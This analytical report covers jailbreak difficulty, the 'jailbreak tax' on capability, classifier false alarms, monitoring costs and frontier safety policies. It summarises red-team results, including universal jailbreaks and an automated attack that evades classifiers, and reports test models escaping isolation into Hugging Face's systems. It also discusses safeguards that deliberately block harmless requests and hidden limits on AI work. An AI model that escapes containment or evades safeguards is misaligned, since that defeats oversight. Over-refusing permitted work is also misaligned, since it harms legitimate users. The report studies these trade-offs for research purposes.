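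The improvement has been uneven. Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In some cases the model answered the Institute's testers without a jailbreak.

More capable models were hardly any safer. The Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public contest, and ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort the developer had put into its defences mattered most. FAR.AI's results fit this, since Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent more than a year improving several layers of safeguards. Timm and colleagues argue that other developers could close most of the gap with methods that are already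 public. Safeguards might therefore improve quite quickly, though stricter classifiers can produce more false alarms.

Safeguards against hacking requests on at least one leading model now also take hours to break. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. Two months later, FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for either OpenAI model it was tried on. This doesn't mean OpenAI had fixed everything in between, because experts who can adapt to what they see may succeed where a fixed set of attacks fails.

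The six or seven hours were experts' time, and the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. In Clymer and colleagues' example, safeguards took up 40 days of a novice's time. But if an expert published the jailbreak, novices could use it until the provider fixed it. The safeguards on the best-defended models therefore probably deter casual misuse, but the delay they impose on a skilled group may be short compared with the rest of the work of building a weapon.

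### The jailbreak tax

Even a jailbreak that gets an answer every time may not get a good one. FAR.AI's leaderboard checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Researchers measure the loss of quality with the jailbreak tax:

**jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy**

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, normally scores 64.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its average score under a range of jailbreaks was 39.1%. The jailbreak tax, which is the share of the normal score lost, is (64.6 − 39.1) / 64.6, or about 39%.

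This formula can make the loss look smaller than it is. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Haiku's margin over guessing fell 64%, from 39.6 points to 14.1.

It is difficult to measure how much a jailbreak worsens a model's answers to dangerous questions, because only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and the comparison requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by instructing or fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless questions on biology or mathematics, then using jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. The questions had known answers and the original models didn't refuse them, so the team could measure how much each jailbreak reduced accuracy.

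They also tested refusals that a developer had trained into its model. They reworded school mathematics problems in sinister terms, so that a problem about apples might become one about bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. Because the odd wording might itself have confused the model, they kept only problems it could solve when unicorns or magic potions replaced the sinister terms.

Some of the eight attacks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst cut accuracy in mathematics by 92%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to more than 99% of the sinister problems, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model would lose. Larger models did not do better either, since the 405-billion-parameter Llama lost about as much as the smaller ones under most attacks. Reversing the added refusals directly, by fine-tuning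 or with a new instruction, left the models performing about as well as before. So the losses came from the jailbreaks and not from the refusal training, which agrees with the other evidence that safety training leaves a model's knowledge intact.

A later study by researchers at Anthropic makes it much less likely that jailbreaks spoil a good part of the help they unlock, which a provider might have hoped from the earlier results. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from people with experience of attacking deployed safeguards. The team measured the effect on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Attackers would try to get the best answers they could, so the team prompted the models in ten different ways for each jailbreak and kept the best score.

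The table shows scores for the weakest model and the strongest, Opus 4.6, which the team also ran at maximum thinking effort.

| Test | Haiku 4.5: normal and jailbroken | Tax | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort: normal and jailbroken | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP (biology related to weapons) | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
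| VCT (virology) | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |
| Average | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss comes from the cloning questions. Without them, its average loss would be about 3.5%. Extra thinking also reduced the loss, which averaged about 11% at the model's ordinary setting.

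Many jailbreaks make a request harder to understand, and the weaker models often failed to understand it. Stronger models could usually work out the question and then answer it normally. Longer and more elaborate jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more, but on almost every jailbreak the stronger models lost no more performance than the weaker ones.

For planning, a jailbroken model's remaining score matters more than the percentage it lost. On every test, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort beat Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller model, working normally. On the hard science questions, Opus 4.6 scored 87.3% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.2%. A provider that relied on the performance loss from jailbreaking to keep a model below some level of danger could lose that protection with its next model, even if the safeguards were just as strong. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers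 not count on this loss in a safety case without testing the particular model, jailbreak and task.

They studied only Anthropic's models, but other groups have reached similar conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute says its universal jailbreaks extract answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken.

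### Why the two studies differ

The numbers aren't directly comparable because Nikolić and colleagues' 92% is the worst result from any attack, while Zhu and colleagues' 33.1% and 7.7% are averages over 28 jailbreaks and five tests. Both teams found some jailbreaks that barely reduced the model's performance, and an attacker would prefer those if they got past the safeguards.

The measured loss also depends on the kind of test. The largest losses Nikolić found were in mathematics, where a model has to work out the answer and a single slip makes it wrong. Zhu used multiple-choice questions, which limit the measured tax. A model that normally gets 80% right on a four-option test would still get about 25% by guessing every answer, a loss of only 69%.

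The attacks also differed. The heaviest losses in Nikolić's experiments came from attacks that rewrote the request, which can change the question. Zhu's team used jailbreaks from which the original question could be recovered, then looked for the best way to prompt the model under each. No single way of prompting was best in more than about a fifth of cases, so researchers who use only one will usually underestimate what a jailbroken model can do.

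Nikolić measured accuracy only on questions that the jailbroken model answered, while Zhu measured it over the whole test, so a refusal would count as a wrong answer. This should have made Zhu's figures for lost accuracy higher, so correcting for it would, if anything, widen the gap between the studies.

The remaining difference between the studies is the models they tested. Nikolić found no benefit from size among Llama models, which seems to contradict Zhu's main finding, but the three Llamas all belong to one generation from 2024. The Claude models cover a wider range of ability, and the best result came from a model that was allowed to reason at length. Quite possibly, better reasoning reduces the tax a lot while size alone does little, though neither study tested this directly. Since the leading models of late 2026 are well ahead of Opus 4.6, the lower figure is the better guide for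 short questions.

### Longer tasks may suffer more

Building a weapon or breaking into a network takes more than answers to short questions. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbroken models lost more performance on tests that required more reasoning. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the weapons-related biology questions, which mostly test recall. The pattern was clear in the stronger models but absent in Haiku 4.5, which did badly on every test. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because they used only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

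Nine of the jailbreaks were also tested on an agent that had to complete open-ended biology tasks by searching the web, using tools and delegating work to other agents. The agent ran on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals couldn't affect the result. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. The jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the short tests. The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

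Small losses compound over a long task. If a jailbreak made each of ten independent steps only 5% less likely to succeed, that would be enough to cause a loss this large.

But the figure is preliminary and could be wrong in either direction. The team tested each jailbreak on only 30 tasks. The agents often dropped their disguise partway through a run, for a quarter to three quarters of its length, and a real monitor would probably have noticed. Keeping up the disguise throughout might have reduced their ability further. On the other hand, the team adapted jailbreaks made for single questions, and a determined attacker could design one for agents that might preserve more ability. An earlier study that Nikolić and colleagues cite found little loss on agent tasks, though it tested only one jailbreak.

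An attacker could also avoid some of the loss by using the jailbroken model only for the dangerous steps. Much of a long project, such as ordering equipment or learning ordinary laboratory skills, is harmless in itself, and the attacker can get help with it from the same model without a jailbreak. Zhu's experiment applied the jailbreak to the whole task, so it doesn't measure how well this would work.

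### Getting past the safeguards without losing the ability

A jailbreak is dangerous only if it gets past the safeguards and leaves the model able to help, and many do only one of these. Most of those in Zhu's study couldn't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. Some elaborate ones got past a classifier for 52% to 92% of harmful biology requests, but reduced the model's performance by about a third. If an attacker used one that succeeded 70% of the time, an estimate that assumed no safeguards would overstate the help they got by about a factor of two.

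The strongest automated attack in the study evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time while reducing Opus 4.6's performance at maximum effort by only about 2%. The UK AI Security Institute had announced the attack in February 2026.

A provider therefore shouldn't rely on jailbreaks to weaken a model enough to make it safe. It should assume that a leading model, once jailbroken, keeps nearly all of its ability on short questions. For long tasks, it could assume a larger loss if it had tested the model on similar tasks with jailbreaks designed for them, but the 40% loss is too uncertain to use in place of such tests.

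The chance of getting past the safeguards varies widely between providers and domains. Assuming that refusals will fail is realistic for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and for Grok 4.5 on chemical weapons. For biological misuse of the best-defended models, that assumption is probably too pessimistic for a novice working alone and about right for a skilled team with plenty of time. A company choosing a hosted model could ask the provider how long experts needed to break the model's safeguards in the domain that worries the company, whether they could adapt their attacks, and how recently they tried.

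## What does planning for the worst case cost?

A provider that doesn't trust its model's refusals has to add other safeguards, and the strictest of these also block people who mean no harm. Experts had difficulty breaking the best-defended models partly because of safeguards that also blocked customers with ordinary questions. Developers also need more computing and release their models later. Less visibly, some research is never done because the model it needs is unavailable.

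### Harmless requests that a model won't answer

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a few trusted partners in cyber defence the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. When Fable's classifiers detect a possibly dangerous request about hacking, the service passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

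According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), no classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". The margin catches some dangerous requests that would otherwise get through. It also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, which may unlock something inside the margin without reaching anything harmful. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Anthropic launch. The company expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

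In a later article, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find, testing encryption protocols | Block a large fraction |
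| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs or captured malware | Allow, with some false alarms |

The safety margin covers much of the third category and a little of the fourth. Anthropic deliberately blocks requests from penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, because a criminal's requests would look the same. The difference is whether the system's owner gave permission, which a classifier can't detect. A more accurate classifier would reduce false alarms for someone fixing a bug, but it wouldn't help the penetration tester.

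Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, and US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic then widened the margin again by adding a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models from three companies could find the vulnerabilities that Amazon's technique had exposed. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the breach was minor. But if its tests were right, programmers got more false alarms and very little added protection, because an attacker could have used one of the other models.

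### How common are the false alarms?

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct alarms, so false alarms also occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. But the average hides big differences between users. An accountant might never trigger the safeguards, while a virologist might trigger them in almost every session.

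Even a good classifier will mostly stop innocent people if very few users are dangerous. Suppose one biology conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches every malicious one but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations for each malicious one. If a false alarm costs the user $5 in lost time, stopping one malicious conversation costs about $5,000. That is a low price for stopping a conversation that could have contributed to an epidemic, but a high one if the conversation would only have produced a slightly better phishing email. Stopping the conversation is also worth less if the malicious user can get the same help from another model.

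Anthropic traded usefulness for safety when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that a skilled attacker could disguise the work as ordinary research. But legitimate research can also look dangerous. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

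On 7 August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on a more detailed set of rules. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, by about 85%. The change mainly helps people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and doctors and nurses who want help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

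The cyber safeguards have loosened as well. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Some of the drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Penetration testing, exploit writing and the search for flaws in compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

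Both percentages are reductions from a deliberately high starting point, so a customer can't tell from them how often a harmless request still fails. Outsiders can estimate that rate by giving the model harmless exam questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* took this approach, but it warns that its rates are a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. A company that depends on the answer would have to repeat the test regularly, preferably using requests from its own work.

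Benchmark scores give another rough measure of how much stricter safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, so most of the five-point gap probably comes from Fable's stricter safeguards, although some of it could be chance. Anthropic had an Opus model finish the tasks that the safeguards interrupted, so a customer whose software stops when a request fails would lose more performance.

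Besides causing refusals, planning for the worst case can mean retaining customers' data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes how Anthropic keeps this data for 30 days to detect new attacks and abuse spread over many requests, which is a burden for a hospital or law firm. Anthropic has since let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without this retention, and it is introducing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account.

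The software developer Willison (2026) noted that at launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with some AI development work without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That share is small, but a hidden limit can do more damage than an open refusal, because a researcher who gets a poor result may abandon a good idea without knowing that the provider had weakened the model.

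### Scoring refusals and answers together

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals of harmful requests. Scale Labs, which made a benchmark called FORTRESS, notes that safety evaluations have rarely balanced resistance to misuse against usefulness. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index that tries to balance the two. The index combines versions of FORTRESS and three other public tests with a new test of whether refusals withstand common jailbreaks. For each type of harm, it includes harmful and harmless requests.

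The final score is an average of two rates: how often the model refuses the harmful requests, and how often it answers the harmless ones. Refusals get more weight. If refusals had *w* times the weight of answers in an ordinary weighted average, the score would be

**score = (w × refusal rate + answer rate) / (w + 1)**

When a score averages the rate of refusing harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, the weight on each rate can determine which model scores higher. Suppose a strict model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 90% and answers 95%. With equal weights, the lenient model scores higher, 92.5 to 89.5. If refusals of harmful requests count double, the strict model scores higher, 92.7 to 91.7. A buyer who worries mostly about refusals of harmless requests should therefore look at the two rates separately.

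Artificial Analysis gave refusals more weight because it started with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The weighting makes sense for those harms, but starting with them means the index covers little of the ambiguous work where false alarms are most damaging, such as penetration testing or vaccine research. Artificial Analysis plans to add more nuanced harms later.

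The index also uses a limited worst case. It tests hosted models through the provider's own service but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, since someone who downloads a model can leave them out. The same person could also remove the refusals trained into the weights, so a high refusal rate is more reassuring for a hosted model than for an open one.

Tests of this kind can also miss redirected requests. OR-Bench, a public benchmark that the index adapts, includes many harmless prompts that sound sensitive. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, which covers 26 models, a program identifies refusals by looking for stock phrases. If a service gave a prompt to a weaker model without telling the user, the program would count the answer as a success, even though the user had lost the better answer they were paying for.

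### What developers pay

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the most concrete estimate of the resources a developer needs to plan for the worst case. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and use of tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so a false alarm can interrupt both research and customers' work.

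At that rate, monitoring adds about $200,000 to every $1 million spent on running the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring. Even on a cluster used only for running and monitoring these models, monitoring would take 20 parts in 120, or a sixth.

The estimate also doesn't apply to ordinary customer traffic. It covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools, as well as all tool use by Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. The monitors look for unauthorised actions by the model itself, such as stealing data or trying to defeat safeguards. The 20% is therefore mainly the overhead of not trusting a model's good behaviour during development. Protecting customers' conversations against misuse could require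 more or less.

OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek. But computing used for monitoring isn't available for training or for serving users. Staff time is limited too. Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch.

Delay can cost a developer even more. Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches.

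Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5 in June. It estimated that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so it released the model with a very broad one. Professional biologists would have gone without Fable's help in either case, but everyone else got the model sooner. A wide safety margin is therefore usually better for users than a delay, provided it stops attackers. Delay makes more sense if the developer doubts that even a broad classifier would stop them.

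Investors don't necessarily punish such caution. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. But share prices can rise for many reasons, and a smaller developer that needs the revenue from its next release might not survive a pause of several months.

### Defenders, researchers and smaller organisations

Restrictions hinder defenders most when their work resembles an attack. Anthropic cites a long-standing view among security specialists that finding a flaw and reporting it responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Even so, it set out to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't. It reasoned that attackers gain little from a flaw that many models can find, but a lot from one that only Fable can find. But defenders can't easily find that second kind of flaw without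 Fable either, and it will still be there if an attacker later gets an equally capable model without the same restriction. Fable 5.1's more permissive rule on vulnerabilities therefore helps defenders substantially.

People who favour open weights add that researchers can inspect and alter a downloaded model in ways a hosted service doesn't allow. Arditi's team found the direction that controls refusal by working with the internals of 13 open-weight models, and much of the evidence on whether safety training lasts comes from similar experiments. If developers had offered all those models only through a chat window, deployers would know much less about how easily refusals fail.

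Open weights also help organisations with little money or bargaining power. A small hospital can run a model on its own machines, keep patients' records there and adapt the model to its own language or specialism. The provider can't raise the price, retune the classifier or withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June. A large company may get fewer restrictions through a verified-user programme, but a two-person charity may not have the time or paperwork to apply. Restricting access also lets a few companies and governments decide whose work is legitimate.

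Those who favour restriction reply that a release can't be reversed, and that the people it harms may not have benefited from it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer enforce any. Anthropic similarly worries that another developer could train a model on Claude's outputs, a process called distillation, and release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards.

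They can also argue that the loss is smaller than it looks. A biologist who can't use Fable 5 can still use Opus 5, and a researcher can study refusals on an open-weight model that is well behind the frontier. Restriction often delays a benefit by months instead of removing it. This argument is weaker for research on the newest models, since a safeguard that works on an older model may fail on a stronger one.

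Whether broad access does more good than harm depends on how quickly defenders can act. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, so broad access to a tool that finds flaws may leave everyone safer. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The case for broad access is therefore stronger for finding software flaws than for advanced virology.

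Worst-case planning doesn't always lead to restriction. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss contributed to its decision to release the weights. If a model is harmless even without refusals, a worst-case test gives its developer a good reason to share it. If the developer instead assumes the model is dangerous without testing it, users lose something useful for no gain in safety.

### Less reward for better safeguards

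If an assessor rates every model by what it could do without safeguards, improving the safeguards can't improve the rating. In the four-factor formula, the assessor sets the chance of getting past the safeguards to one, however much the developer spends on them. A developer could double its safety staff, pay for monitoring and accept false alarms that annoy its customers, and still get the same rating as a competitor that did none of this.

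A worst-case rating ignores large differences. If Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities, it would rate them as equally risky, even though FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks cheaply for Grok and found none for Fable. It would also rate a hosted model as no safer than the same model with its weights on the internet, so publishing the weights would not worsen the model's rating.

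One benefit of ignoring safeguards is that it encourages developers to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, for example by filtering the pretraining text, because better refusals won't improve its rating. This might be a better use of money than another layer of refusals that someone will eventually break. But filtering probably helps less against hacking than against biological weapons, so safeguards matter more for hacking.

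Developers have reasons to invest in safeguards besides their risk ratings. One is market-like pressure, which Amodei says can spread good practice. He asks new recruits who joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic will exaggerate how much such a practice mattered to them. Customers can apply similar pressure if they can compare providers. To help them do so, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also launched a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that some leading developers already use.

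Liability gives developers another reason to build safeguards. Amodei wants AI companies to be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Under such a rule, good safeguards could help a developer in court even if its risk rating gave no credit for them. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but argues that it isn't enough alone because the incentives don't align. One reason may be that a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its own value, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the harms that worst-case planning mainly addresses.

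### The danger of testing without safeguards

To find out what a model could do in the worst case, testers have to build a version that will do it. That version is useful to a thief or a malicious employee, particularly if the testers have also trained it on dangerous tasks. The developer has to protect its weights, restrict access to it and log its use.

Tests also become more dangerous as they become more realistic. A model answering multiple-choice questions about viruses can do little harm. To learn whether it could carry out a whole project, testers may give it tools, a computer and hours to work, and it can then cause harm during the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's systems.

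Safer testing is slower and more expensive. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for software that models write, and has designed its networks so that one compromised system doesn't by itself open a route to the internet. In August, a significant number of its research workloads were still on hold, waiting for staff to move them to the new environments. A large laboratory can afford these precautions, though they use time and money it could spend on other safety work. A university group or small company may have to choose between a less realistic test and one it can't safely contain.

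## How should a risk assessment combine the worst case with observed behaviour?

Testing a model without its safeguards costs money and creates some danger, so a developer needs a good reason to do it. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. Both sets give only a lower bound on the possible harm, since testers may not bring out everything a model can do and can't try every jailbreak.

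### Four combinations of ability and refusal

Bowen's team sorts models by the two results and says what access each combination supports.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Access it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities | Refuses reliably | Probably safe as a hosted service or as open weights |
| No dangerous abilities | Refuses weakly | May still be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
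| Dangerous abilities | Refuses reliably | A restricted hosted service, with no release of weights, and fine-tuning only once the safeguards are highly reliable |
| Dangerous abilities | Refuses weakly | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

Refusals change the immediate decision only for a hosted model with dangerous abilities. For open weights, the test without safeguards settles the matter.

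One objection is that a developer needs to show only that a model can't help with a weapon or that it reliably refuses to, not both. Bowen's team replies that doing both tests is still useful. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards would work on a more dangerous successor, and ability tests on a model that refuses reliably show how bad a failure would be. The reply is convincing for a developer that keeps training stronger models, but a company that runs one small open-weight model has less to gain from the extra test.

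The team applied the scheme to four leading models of the time. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated dangerous ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the released models almost never refused. It then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

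| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If accuracy above 60% is unacceptable, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release. o1 might be safe as a hosted model, and the other two might be safe even as open weights. If the limit is 80%, all four might be safe to release, and GPT-4o's high compliance is only a warning about later models.

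So the classification depends heavily on a cut-off that nobody had tied to real harm, and the team presents the exercise as an illustration. The refusal figures are also weak evidence, because a rate of 10–15% is only about four to six requests out of 39, and the team didn't try to jailbreak the models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro later refused every direct request, but a public jailbreak got past its safeguards within 15 minutes. "Refuses reliably" has to mean that a model refuses even under attack, and Bowen's recommendations include a separate test of how easily someone could get round the safeguards.

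In early 2025, few developers reported results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without defining the term, and Google reported only on the model with its safeguards. Bowen's team accepts that some details are too dangerous to publish. It suggests that developers give those details to a government institute and tell the public only whether a model crossed a threshold.

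### What company policies and the law ask for

Most large developers now have a written policy for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. A common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. The threshold concerns what the model can do, so a developer can't get below it by training the model to refuse.

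Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available tools. The amount of effort depends on the access OpenAI plans to give. If it will release the weights, for example, testers should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A later decision to offer fine-tuning or publish the weights can require a new assessment of the same model.

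OpenAI takes safeguards into account at the next stage. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, staff write a report on how severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each route to harm, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't get dangerous help because the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access won't misuse it. An internal advisory group then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the company's leaders decide.

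OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026 shows how the two stages work together. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rates the model "Critical" for hacking, the company's highest level, because Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Some of the published results came from the special access OpenAI gives defenders, not from the ordinary product. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and classifiers and monitoring added further protection. OpenAI first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

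The safeguards didn't change Astra's rating, but whether OpenAI could release it depended on them. This answers much of the worry that worst-case ratings give developers no reason to improve their safeguards. However, a great deal then depends on OpenAI's judgement of whether its own product's safeguards are good enough for release. The 91.5% figure can't settle that, because a determined attacker would look for more jailbreaks like those in the other 8.5%.

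In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building, and that outside organisations will help revise it.

SB 53, a California law, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also apply to the largest developers. The code's second draft would have required developers to compare a model's risk "with and without safety and security mitigations", which is close to what Bowen's team wanted. The team warned that later drafts might drop this requirement, so the final code may not include it.

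OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company interprets and meets its duties under the final code and SB 53. Other developers may comply differently. OpenAI again sorts models into tiers mostly by ability, then considers the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, the company adds safeguards or doesn't release the model. It also leaves a safety margin, and has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The document covers much smaller harms than the *Preparedness Framework*. It applies to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

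Google DeepMind follows a similar order in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), going from inherent risk to mitigation, then to residual risk and a decision on whether to accept it. In ordinary risk management, inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. The framework's thresholds are again levels of ability, and the new version adds another kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

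Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy set the safeguards required at each level of ability. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0 substantially changed the policy in February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and centres on Risk Reports, with procedures for publication and outside review. The old safety levels now appear in an appendix. Under the original policy, a safeguard counted if it met a standard set in advance. A report leaves more room for argument, so the quality of the outside review matters more.

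### Harm beyond what existing tools allow

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools allow, so any estimate depends on which tools count as existing.

OpenAI uses two baselines. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. When judging whether safeguards are sufficient, the company also considers the risk from other developers' current models and the evidence about how well those models are protected.

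The choice of baseline can change the answer a lot. Suppose a novice's chance of making a weapon is 1 in 10,000 with the tools of 2021, 3 in 10,000 with the best rival model, and 4 in 10,000 with a new one. The new model adds 3 in 10,000 compared with the 2021 tools but only 1 in 10,000 compared with the rival. The larger figure is more useful for judging how dangerous AI has become. The smaller one is more useful for judging what this release would change, but used alone it can hide a series of small increases in risk, as OpenAI's researchers warned in their work on gpt-oss.

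A rival's model also counts only as far as attackers can use it. An open-weight model without refusals is available to anyone with the hardware to run it, while a hosted model with strong safeguards may be just as capable but give attackers very little help.

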